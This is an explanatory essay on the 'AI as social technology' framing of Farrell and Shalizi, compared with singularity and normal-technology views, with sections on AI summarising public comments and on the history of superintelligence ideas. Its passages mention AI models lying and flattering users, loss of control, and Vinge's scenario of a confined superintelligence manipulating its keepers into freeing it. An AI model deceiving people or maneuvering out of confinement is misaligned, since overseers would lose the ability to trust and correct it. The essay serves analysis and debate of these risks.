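# Science fiction, "AI as social technology" and how AI risk is discussed

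## The claim that AI debates grew out of 1990s science fiction

In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Social Technology*, an essay by Henry Farrell, a scholar of international affairs at Johns Hopkins University, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. It opens with the claim that "our debates about 'AI' grow out of 1990s science fiction." Farrell and Shalizi are referring mainly to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that machines would soon surpass human intelligence and end the human era.

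Farrell and Shalizi argue that many of the people who built and funded modern artificial intelligence (AI) adopted this vision from 1990s science fiction and planned their companies around it. The vision is at least twenty years older than the technology that now seems to confirm it. Farrell and Shalizi like the novels but criticise non-fiction that borrows the novelists' plots without their caution. They think this genre is more likely to mislead clever people than to guide public action. They prefer to treat AI as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, like markets and bureaucracies.

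The essay contains little evidence for its opening sentence. For the history, Farrell and Shalizi cite two books from 2025, Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, and then turn to their main subject, bureaucracy. Farrell admires Becker's book and reposted a review of it in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026). Farrell and Shalizi also decline to test their approach against the one they criticise. They write that a test would unfairly favour their own approach, because a detailed description is almost bound to be more accurate than a stylised one.

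### What the terms mean

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network. It consists of a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the one below. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the basic exercise used to train such a network. The model receives a passage of text with the last word missing and predicts that word. When the prediction is wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, so that the right word becomes more likely next time.

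Developers call this first stage pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science for policymakers, it uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has absorbed a broad range of information and can continue almost any text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

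In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of the work they want from it, and reward it for some outputs and penalise it for others. Sometimes the reward depends on what human judges prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can depend on whether the answer is correct, which a computer can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them, and less from making models bigger. Developers also add software that lets a model plan, use tools and take actions on a computer, and they call the result an agent.

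Novels and film plots enter a model mostly in pretraining, along with much of the rest of the internet, while developers' intentions enter mostly in post-training. A model rewarded when its code runs is also learning from something other than human writing, which complicates describing it as a summary of human text.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Roughly, it is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* specifies "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute even the ideas of intelligence and generality. Farrell and Shalizi call AGI "a loose notion in urgent search of an empirical approximation".

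Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly everything. People who expect it often expect it to arrive through an intelligence explosion. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so an AI that did it better than people could design a better AI, which could design a better one still. On this view, the Singularity is the moment when change becomes so fast that it transforms the human condition and nobody can foresee what follows. These terms have since spread well beyond the people who coined them. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) opens its complaint about the field's metaphors with this episode.

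Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system does or aims at and what its developers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without being powerful, as when a chatbot flatters its users although its developers wanted it to be candid. Loss of control is the more serious possibility that AI systems act against people's intentions and nobody can correct them in time.

In the social sciences, a sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a desirable or feared future, tied to a technology and built into institutions through budgets, laws, research programmes and company charters. It differs from a popular story because people have organised something around it. Farrell and Shalizi in effect describe an imaginary when they write that AI's founders built business strategies on the Singularity, though they call it a myth.

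### Three framings of AI

The singularity framing is the view that AI may soon exceed human intelligence, improve itself rapidly and either escape human control or transform human life. Its best-known recent statement is AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) find a similar outlook among many chief executives of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, who conclude that safety requires slowing the technology down. People with this outlook worry most about loss of control, up to and including human extinction. The word "singularity" comes mostly from their opponents. Farrell observes in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) that AI 2027 does not mention the Singularity, though he thinks its argument rests on the idea.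 Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not appeal to novels either. Kokotajlo points to the behaviour of existing systems. "We're catching our AIs lying", he told the *New York Times* in an interview that Prospect magazine quotes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see AI as a normal technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades because products, habits, organisations and laws had to change first. They expect the same of AI however capable it becomes. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that self-improvement would not remove the delay, since many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system and better technical design cannot remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious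 drawbacks. They give priority to the kinds of risk that earlier technologies also brought, such as inequality, lost jobs and concentrated power. Their general remedy is resilience, the capacity of institutions to absorb unpredicted shocks.

In his long reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander first attacks the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were describing advanced AI as transformative, expecting its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and planning to measure how close AI had come to automating AI research. They still held that people and organisations would set the pace.

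Farrell and Shalizi developed the social-technology framing with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models should not be seen primarily as intelligent agents. They let people draw on and rearrange what others have written and recorded, so writing, print, markets and bureaucracies are better comparisons than steam or electricity, which changed society but are not themselves social arrangements. This framing puts institutional risks first. When an office adopts a model, some people may gain power over others, and the simplified picture of the world that both officials and models rely on (a coarse-graining, in the essay's term) may leave out some people's circumstances.

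Farrell and Shalizi are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to *AI 2027*, since both pairs reject the idea of AI as a new species with plans of its own. But Farrell and Shalizi do not think the word "normal" fits. They think the Industrial Revolution was the real Singularity, that it has been going on for two centuries, and that AI is its latest stage. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. He thinks social scientists should supply those arguments but says they are not ready to.

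### Four claims in one

The case against the singularity framing combines four claims: that today's ideas about AGI descend from fiction, that those stories still shape what experts and the public think, that their influence distorts how people assess risk, and that the social-technology framing leads to better assessments. A reader could accept the first claim and reject the rest, or agree that people misjudge AI's risks but attribute this to something other than fiction.

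The claim about descent can be checked against documents that show who wrote what and when, whom they cited, and what the founders of AI companies said they had read. The date in Farrell and Shalizi's sentence needs some care, because Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces thinking machines in fiction to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and to 1940s stories by Isaac Asimov and Murray Leinster. Anything new from the 1990s must therefore be narrower than the idea of a thinking machine, and the obvious candidate is runaway self-improvement. But Vinge made his 1993 prediction in an essay, not a story, and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion, so ideas may have travelled from scientists to novelists as well as the other way.

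Bender asserts that the stories still influence people, and that scientists who speak of thinking machines rely on what their audiences already know from science fiction. That would need to be tested with surveys and experiments, whereas *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn 2026) offers anecdotes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alluded to the film *Her* when introducing a new version of ChatGPT, and AI researchers make nervous jokes about Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. These anecdotes show that people in the industry know the films and expect others to know them, but not that the films shaped anyone's beliefs, since a person who already worried about AI for other reasons would use the same films as shorthand. A survey that found more worry among science-fiction fans wouldn't show that the fiction caused it either.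 Researchers could test this better by giving a story to some people at random, withholding it from others and comparing what the two groups then believe.

Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of fiction about AI, and Finn also argues that this fiction shapes how they behave. Researchers can test this directly by changing the training text. If training on stories about machines that behave badly makes a model behave worse, then those stories have helped to create a real risk. That would count against the view that science fiction only clouds the judgement of people who worry about AI.

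It is harder to show that science fiction distorted the AI debate than that it influenced it, because showing distortion requires an independent idea of how large the risks are. Sinha maintains that the field's mythic vocabulary misdirects public concern and derails policy. Farrell and Shalizi believe that speculation about AGI helped to justify the Trump administration's cuts to the federal bureaucracy, though they grant that the cuts had many other causes. Policy records can show whether officials acted on such ideas and which risks received money and laws as a result. Judging whether the outcome was a distortion also requires knowing what AI systems have done and whether the neglected dangers were larger than the ones that got attention. Tracing a warning to science fiction doesn't answer either question. Talk of world-changing machines also helps to raise capital, as the subtitle of Finn's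 column suggests ("The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer"), and this rival explanation would have to be ruled out too.

It is hard to judge whether the social-technology framing does better than the other two, because it offers no list of forecasts to check. Farrell and Shalizi think AI's consequences are impossible to predict and offer to map them as they happen. The other two camps have some record of prediction. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call the forecast's technical predictions "eerily accurate". They say its predictions about society mostly did not even point in the right direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. They add that the delusions some people developed in long conversations with chatbots surprised most observers, whereas the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate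 elections had not materialised by September 2025.

The evidence is a few examples from one forecaster, chosen by that forecaster's opponents. Still, it suggests that people can foresee the machines fairly well and get the social effects wrong, which is the gap that Farrell and Shalizi want social scientists to fill. But if the singularity camp has been right about capabilities, Farrell and Shalizi's approach, which sets future capabilities aside, could miss the dangers that depend on them. A fairer comparison would examine which framing led people to notice a harm early, and which gave regulators something they could use. It could draw on the behaviour of deployed AI systems and on the history of nuclear energy, genetic engineering and other technologies that people first met in stories.

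## Large language models compared with markets and bureaucracies

Farrell and Shalizi take their theory from Herbert Simon, a twentieth-century scholar who did leading work in economics, political science and computer science. Simon started from the mismatch between the world and people's limited ability to deal with it. A person making a decision considers only a few options, remembers imperfectly, makes mistakes and runs out of time, a condition Simon called bounded rationality. People can rarely optimise, or find the best of all the available options, so they "satisfice", searching until they find one that is good enough.

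Institutions make up for some of these limits. A baker buying flour needs to know its price and quality, but not the state of the harvest or the cost of diesel. Simon saw markets as a way to reduce the information and calculation people need, because they leave each decision to someone who can make it with local knowledge. He thought of firms and bureaucracies in much the same way, calling them "vast distributed computers" in a passage that Farrell quotes in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. On this view, societies were processing information on a large scale long before electronic computers existed.

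### Coarse-grainings, losses and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi restate Simon's idea using a term from complexity science, "coarse-graining", which means a simplified representation that keeps some features of a complex reality and discards the rest. Macaques create one by exchanging signals of submission, which add up to a rough consensus about which monkey would beat which in a fight, so no monkey has to remember every past encounter. People in a village can keep track of each other through gossip. Neither method works for millions of strangers, so large societies rely on impersonal summaries such as prices, census categories, election results and gross domestic product.

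A coarse-graining maps many situations to one label, so someone who sees only the label cannot tell which situation occurred. Farrell and colleagues, in their 2025 *Science* paper, call such summaries "uninvertible" for this reason. Leaving out detail also makes the summary useful, since nobody could trade on a price that listed every fact about production. But the discarded facts still affect events. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks before 2008, which relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market while instability built up there.

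A coarse-graining can also move money from one group to another. Farrell and Shalizi's example comes from historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago. A national grain market needed a few standard grades so buyers could order wheat without inspecting it. The grades helped honest traders but gave a special advantage to the owners of grain elevators, the warehouses that bought and stored farmers' crops.

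Suppose inspectors score wheat out of 100. Anything above 60 is grade one and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while grade two sells for 80 cents. One farmer delivers a bushel that scores 80 and another delivers one that scores 50. The elevator owner pays them a total of $1.80, then mixes the wheat into two bushels that score 65 and sells both as grade one for $2.00. The extra 20 cents comes from the first farmer's wheat, which was better than grade one required but earned no extra money. Chicago's farmers felt robbed, but they found it hard to organise against a system that looked technical and whose unfairness took effort to explain.

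### Why a language model counts as one

Shalizi gives the fullest technical argument in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). A language model is a probability model of text, and its training in predicting the next word amounts to maximising a sum:

log P(word 1) + log P(word 2, given word 1) + log P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) + …

The sum covers the whole body of text, so a common subject contributes far more terms than a rare one. A model with limited capacity therefore gains more by getting the common subject right.

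Language models also lose information through smoothing. Almost every prompt is new, so a model can respond sensibly only by treating the prompt as similar to text in its training data. Smoothing also determines which differences between prompts don't affect the answer. Shalizi regards it as part of why language models are lossy, and also as the reason they work at all.

A language model is a coarse-graining of text. Farrell and Shalizi also call it a social technology because it connects its user to the people who wrote the text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants, the writers of job-hunting handbooks and the workers who rated the model's answers. Engineers with access to the model and its training data can partly trace an output to particular documents.

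The writer William Cullerne Bown objected that language models are cultural technologies but not social ones, since a market produces a single number and an election produces a winner, while a model can produce almost anything. Farrell answered that bureaucratic classification schemes also serve many purposes. His answer seems fair, but it leaves the category so wide that a spreadsheet or a telephone directory would probably qualify too, so calling a machine a social technology gives little information about it. The useful part of the theory is its comparison of what information different systems discard and who is harmed as a result.

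Simon had trouble telling the two sorts of system apart. In January 1956, he and Allen Newell were still waiting for the computer on which they planned to run one of the first AI programs. They wrote the program's subroutines on index cards and gave them to graduate students and to Simon's wife and three children, who carried out the steps by hand and proved theorems in logic. Newell and Simon called their subject "complex information processing", and Shalizi thinks the field would have avoided many of its myths if it had used that name.

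### The rare comment

Public consultation shows how the theory applies to a current use of AI. American agencies publish proposed rules, invite anyone to comment and must respond to significant comments. Suppose an agency wants shops that accept food benefits to stock more fresh food, and 10,000 people write in, nearly all of them about cost or nutrition. One shopkeeper on an island explains that the supply boat comes every second week, so the required milk would spoil. A summarising program groups the comments by similarity. It puts the shopkeeper's letter in the nearest group, "costs to small retailers", and reports that 38% of commenters raised costs. The official who reads the summary learns that retailers dislike costs, but not that the rule cannot work on islands.

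Daniel Berliner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, warns of this kind of loss in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, an essay that Farrell and Shalizi quote at length. He argues that public participation is valuable largely because officials learn from it about problems and solutions they had not thought of. Automated analysis is good at finding broad patterns but poor at recognising novelty.

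*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) offers a fairly direct test. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions, used 18 language models to summarise them and scored how well the summaries captured individual opinions. The models systematically under-represented minority viewpoints. The scores came from another model trained on people's ratings of summaries, and they agreed only moderately with people's own ratings (a correlation of about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect). Minority viewpoints also differ somewhat from lone surprising facts, but a summariser that under-represents an opinion held by many people seems unlikely to preserve a remark made by one.

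Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four language models 1,260 comments from a real consultation about the stocking rules for shops that accept food benefits. All four were good at telling supporters from opponents, with average accuracies between 93% and 96%. But they sorted the same comments into very different themes, from an average of 137 themes for one model to 237 for another. Some of that difference is only in wording, since the measure of overlap treated two names for one theme as two themes. Still, an agency that checked its software in the usual way, by testing whether it could tell support from opposition, would learn nothing about how the software had organised the arguments.

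When the researchers made the models use 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up, the deepest disagreements disappeared. Najera and colleagues think the categories hid the disagreements without resolving them. A human reader also labelled 40 of the comments and could revise those labels after seeing the models' labels. The revisions often introduced ways of framing a comment that none of the models had produced. This result comes from one reader and a small sample, but it fits Berliner's worry.

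*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whose arguments a model would favour. It assembled 42.3 million comments on federal rules and asked language models to write their own comments on 558 proposals. Arguments from personal experience made up 5.8% of people's claims and 0.8% of those by GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Procedural arguments made up 16% of people's claims and 60% of the model's. Four of the five models, when given no special instructions, agreed least often with labour unions. This evidence is indirect, because writing comments is a different task from summarising them, but a summariser with the same leanings would favour people who already make legalistic arguments. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments.

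Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think software could do the opposite. In *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* (2023), they distinguish between collapsing public opinion into themes and "exploding" it. Statisticians have long had ways to find the data points that fit no cluster, and an official can ask a language model for the arguments that appear in only one letter. Schneier and Sanders did not test the idea, and a search for unusual arguments will find letters from cranks as well as from islanders. But they are right that the loss depends partly on what the agency asks for. Agencies also lost information before they had AI. Their staff have reduced comments to major themes for more than half a century, and legislators' offices largely ignore the mass emails that make up most of their mail. Najera's reader had only 40 comments to label, so we can't infer from that case whether a tired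 official with 10,000 would find the shopkeeper's letter.

### Could AGI remove Simon's limits?

If bureaucracies exist because people have limited minds, machines without those limits might transform bureaucracy. Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, makes this argument with Hammond and Krier, who work on AI policy, in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They envision a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. For the more limited AI of 2025, they advised full autonomy only in decisions that are clear, repeatable and fairly simple.

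They imagine two ways of using AGI in government. One is a single vast system that copies itself as needed to work on many tasks in parallel, with the copies sharing information. It would ease the limits on memory, speed and attention that Simon described. The other keeps the offices of the traditional bureaucracy that the sociologist Max Weber described, but fills them with AI agents that work faster and decide more predictably than people.

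Bullock and colleagues also make an argument about fairness that Farrell and Shalizi do not answer directly. The US tax authority audits a high share of the poor families who claim the earned income tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to start the audits automatically. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and also handle the complicated returns of the rich. Better AI might therefore lose less information through coarse-graining, and its errors might fall less heavily on the weak.

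Farrell and Shalizi reply that more computing power would not remove a difficulty administrators face, which is that their agencies have several goals and no common unit in which to measure them. They quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who says "You can't optimize a trade-off". Simon and two co-authors described how the Work Projects Administration, a job-creation agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. For example, plan A might relieve 90,000 families and create 20,000 lasting jobs, while plan B might relieve 50,000 families and create 40,000 jobs. If a lasting job counts as much as a family relieved, plan A scores 110,000 points and plan B scores 90,000. If a job counts three times as much, plan A scores 150,000 and plan B scores 170,000. A computer can do the sums and rule out any plan that is worse on both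 counts, but someone has to choose the weights.

A president or minister could set the weights in advance, but Farrell and Shalizi think agencies don't work that way. As officials carry out a policy, new conflicts between goals turn up at every level. The officials settle many of these by adjusting to one another, and they revise the goals as they go. An official far from the capital may also know something about local conditions that should change the policy, and a machine that transmitted orders perfectly would remove the slack that lets the official act on that knowledge.

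This is a good answer to the idea that AGI could weigh trade-offs objectively. It is weaker as an argument that AI could not do an administrator's job, because human administrators don't optimise trade-offs either. They satisfice, and perhaps a machine could too. Farrell and Shalizi respond that anyone can ask a language model to balance competing goals, but there is no general way to measure how well it did and so no clear way to train it to do better. The same is true of officials, yet we still appoint, question and dismiss them. But Bullock and colleagues note that nobody can punish an AI system as one punishes a person, and that a system shared by many agencies could repeat one bad judgment on a huge scale.

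The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Bullock and colleagues worry that AGI in government could be inscrutable, could pursue goals at odds with its agency's and, above all, could put control in very few hands. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock compares the task to walking a high wire between an overbearing state and a feeble one. The two sides still disagree about how much of government's trouble comes from the limits of human minds and how much from conflicting aims. AGI, if it arrived, could do a lot about those limits, but people with conflicting aims would still face the question of who has the right to decide.

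### Risks that come into view

Farrell and Shalizi are less interested in loss of control than in the harm a system can do while it works roughly as intended.

Blind spots are the simplest case. Chinese developers train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Farrell and Shalizi imagine officials asking such models how to apply the government's doctrine to, say, making ball bearings. The answers might be helpful, but officials who relied on them could stop noticing facts that conflict with the doctrine. They cite a precedent from Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Surveillance has a related weakness, because a government that suppresses all open dissent also suppresses the data from which a model might learn to predict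 it.

People can also game reports. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by measures such as economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the figures. If leaders turned to assessments written by a language model, ambitious officials could order their staff to produce documents for the model to read.

Some losses would be hard to describe, because the categories that a language model uses internally may match no human concept. Someone whom an official turns down under a written rule can quote the rule and dispute it, but someone who suffers because a model treated two different circumstances as the same may know only that things keep going badly. Farrell and Shalizi compare such people to the Chicago farmers, and they expect the resulting political quarrels to be strange and difficult to put into words.

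Even real improvements can have hidden drawbacks. The branches of the US armed forces use different terms for similar things, and language models are very good at translating between them. But some of these terms differ because the branches operate differently, and a smooth translation may hide that until an operation goes wrong. Models can also combine the contents of a filing cabinet in Nebraska with statistics gathered in Florida, which would help an agency find information it already has. Some of the agency's critics would reply that certain freedoms exist because no office could ever combine all those records.

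Bullock and colleagues add an example of enforcement becoming too exact. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police officers usually let it pass. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the American road-safety regulator made the company recall the software. The same strictness would seem harsh if applied to people, and many laws work tolerably because nobody enforces them every time.

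Apart from the work on public comments, most of this is inferred from older institutions. Regulators can use it to decide where to look for problems, but it gives little idea of how common or severe those problems will be.

### From the Industrial Revolution to shoggoths

The theory predates chatbots. In a short 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi wrote that the "Singularity has happened" and identified it with the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi found all the features that people expect of a Singularity in the nineteenth century, including unpredictable technological growth and a disorienting transformation of human life. Markets and modern bureaucracies filled the role of the vast inhuman intelligence. Shalizi thought that this Singularity was over by the end of 1918, but Farrell later dropped the end date.

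Shalizi called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion" and said a fantasy novel, *The Half-Made World*, had brought it back to mind. In 2023, Farrell and Shalizi wrote about shoggoths for the *Economist*. In a story by H. P. Lovecraft, shoggoths are shapeless servants that rebel against their masters, and AI engineers had used them as an image of what might lie beneath a chatbot's friendly surface. Farrell and Shalizi argued that people had lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and electoral democracy.

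The *Science* paper of March 2025 left out the monsters and added Gopnik's idea of a cultural technology, one that changes how people pass knowledge to each other, as writing and printing did. Farrell and colleagues also drew the practical lesson that print eventually got editors and libel laws, and markets got deposit insurance and securities regulators, only because people campaigned for them over a long time. The 2026 essay mostly set culture aside and focused on bureaucracy.

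### Objections

Something can be both a social technology and an agent. A stockbroker rearranges relations between buyers and sellers, works from highly simplified descriptions of companies, and also has private goals. An AI system that negotiated purchases for its user could likewise change a market and pursue an aim within it. If so, evidence that AI resembles a bureaucracy does not count against the singularity framing.

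Farrell and colleagues partly accept this. They claim only that large models are not "primarily" agents, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day have the abilities of an intelligent agent, since human brains have them. They deny that language models have these abilities or will gain them by being made bigger. Shalizi goes further in the 2025 post, arguing that the models do not have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does, and that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi thinks worrying that it might run out of control makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue.

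That is a reasonable account of a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits less well once developers reward the model for results in post-training and connect it to tools. By writing what an agent might have written, the model can then send an email or delete a file. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that training on human feedback moves a model away from just reproducing its source text, and he sees large possibilities there. Someone trying to prevent accidents needs to know what such a system will do, but perhaps not whether it wants anything.

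The card catalogue is an odd comparison given Shalizi's 2010 post. There he wrote that markets and bureaucracies had an "implacable drive" to expand and treated people "like straw dogs", though he insisted that they had no purposes and were not even intelligent. If systems without minds could do that, AI need not be an agent to escape control. Farrell and colleagues call talk of superintelligent agents a distraction from the real problems, but their own theory gives a reason to take this version of the danger seriously.

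The argument from lossiness has a different weakness. Simon's theory begins with the limits of human minds, which are lossy too, yet people have invented calculus and nuclear weapons. Showing that lossiness will hold AI back would require showing how much information AI must lose and which abilities depend on that information, which Farrell and Shalizi do not attempt. They usually claim only that AI will have different blind spots from older institutions and that statistical models do worse in unusual situations than in common ones. A model could fit that description and still handle unusual situations better than most people do.

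Farrell and Shalizi offer one reason to expect a lasting difference between AI and bureaucracies. They quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observed in 2019 that an official who meets a strange case uses it to rethink what the policy means. An algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with misplaced confidence. This difference matters to anyone with an unusual problem, but it depends on how a system learns, and Bullock and colleagues expect more general systems to cope better with novelty. Farrell and Shalizi extend the point to forms of AI that nobody has invented yet, but an argument from 2019 cannot support that claim.

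It is also hard to say what would prove the framing wrong. Farrell and Shalizi say that AI-written reports might strengthen senior officials against their subordinates or subordinates against them, depending on the details, so either outcome would fit the framing. They decline to forecast and concede that complex descriptions are often far less useful than simple ones.

They predict more than they admit, though. They write that no plausible AGI descended from current technology could replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise, which is a bold forecast. They also offer a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will prove harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope. The claim about rare information could be tested now. Spangher and colleagues have linked hundreds of thousands of commenters' claims to provisions in the final rules. Researchers could give old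 consultations to a language model and to experienced officials who had not seen them, and count how many of the comments that changed a rule each picked out. If the model found as many as the officials did, including the unusual ones, there would be much less reason to worry about the shopkeeper on the island.

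## What the documents show about where the ideas came from

Farrell and Shalizi open with a claim about dates, which can be checked against what people wrote before the 1990s. Mathematicians had published the main ideas of the singularity framing as nonfiction by 1965. But some of these mathematicians also read and mentioned stories about thinking machines, so the ideas are hard to trace to a single source.

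### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

Histories of the Singularity usually start with a remark about John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did much of the early work on computers. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their known form.

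Accounts of this history rely heavily on this one sentence, but the obituary supplied the word "singularity" and a mood, not a theory of AI. The sentence does not mention thinking machines, and Ulam does not make clear which of the two friends used the word. Just before this sentence, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that the obituary's first draft was "written in haste", though there was still time for changes.

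Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, was more explicit. In a 1951 lecture, which Current Affairs quotes in an essay on the singularity, he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. He added that Samuel Butler had described such an outcome in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel published almost eighty years earlier, in 1872.

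Butler, in turn, had recently read *On the Origin of Species* and was struck by how fast machinery was developing when he sent a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. Taylor and Dorin describe the letter, titled "Darwin Among the Machines", in their review of early writing on machines that reproduce and evolve. The idea had passed from biology to a newspaper, a novel and a mathematician's lecture before any computer could play decent chess.

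I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described how the runaway would happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

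Good's better-known paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", appeared in 1965 and gave the intelligence explosion its name. It grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note by Good reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine, his term for what people now call superintelligence, would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

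Good also had to explain why anyone would build an ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in making a machine as clever as a man, since it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the money. The paper was a forecast as well as a thought experiment. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

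In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat cites a 1996 interview in which Good recalled that studying artificial neural networks had moved him to write the paper. Good had read the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 book on how neurons learn, and IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple patterns. Barrat dates IBM's request to 1960 and the idea of the intelligence explosion to Good's talks of 1962, but the 1959 report shows that Good had the idea earlier. Despite this discrepancy, Good himself named a piece of engineering as an influence.

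Yet Good also gave fiction some credit. After his passage about the last invention, he wrote that people made this point "so seldom outside of science fiction", and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." When Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, he stopped just before those two sentences. Good evidently knew that science fiction writers had made the point more often than scientists, though he did not say he had learned it from them.

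Journalists had also connected computers with old stories by then. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) listed the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines as versions of one ancient fear, and said the computer was now making it real. Complaints that fiction colours people's view of AI could have begun at about the same time as the field's first forecasts.

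### Vinge's 1993 paper

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. He signed the paper as a member of the mathematics department at San Diego State University. A slightly different version came out that winter in the *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with a broader readership.

He saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single mind. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

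Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Critics complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the prediction could fail. If single neurons turned out to be much more powerful than most researchers believed, the best computers of 1992 might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design, and no machine would ever wake up.

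The part of the paper closest to today's arguments about loss of control is a reply to Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Drexler expected superhuman machines and thought people could use them safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. In about five minutes of the masters' time, the prisoner would have ten years to think, and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition among people would favour those rivals.

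The same reasoning led him to think that nobody could prevent the Singularity. Each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Good came to a similar view. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good recalled opening his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. By then he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines.

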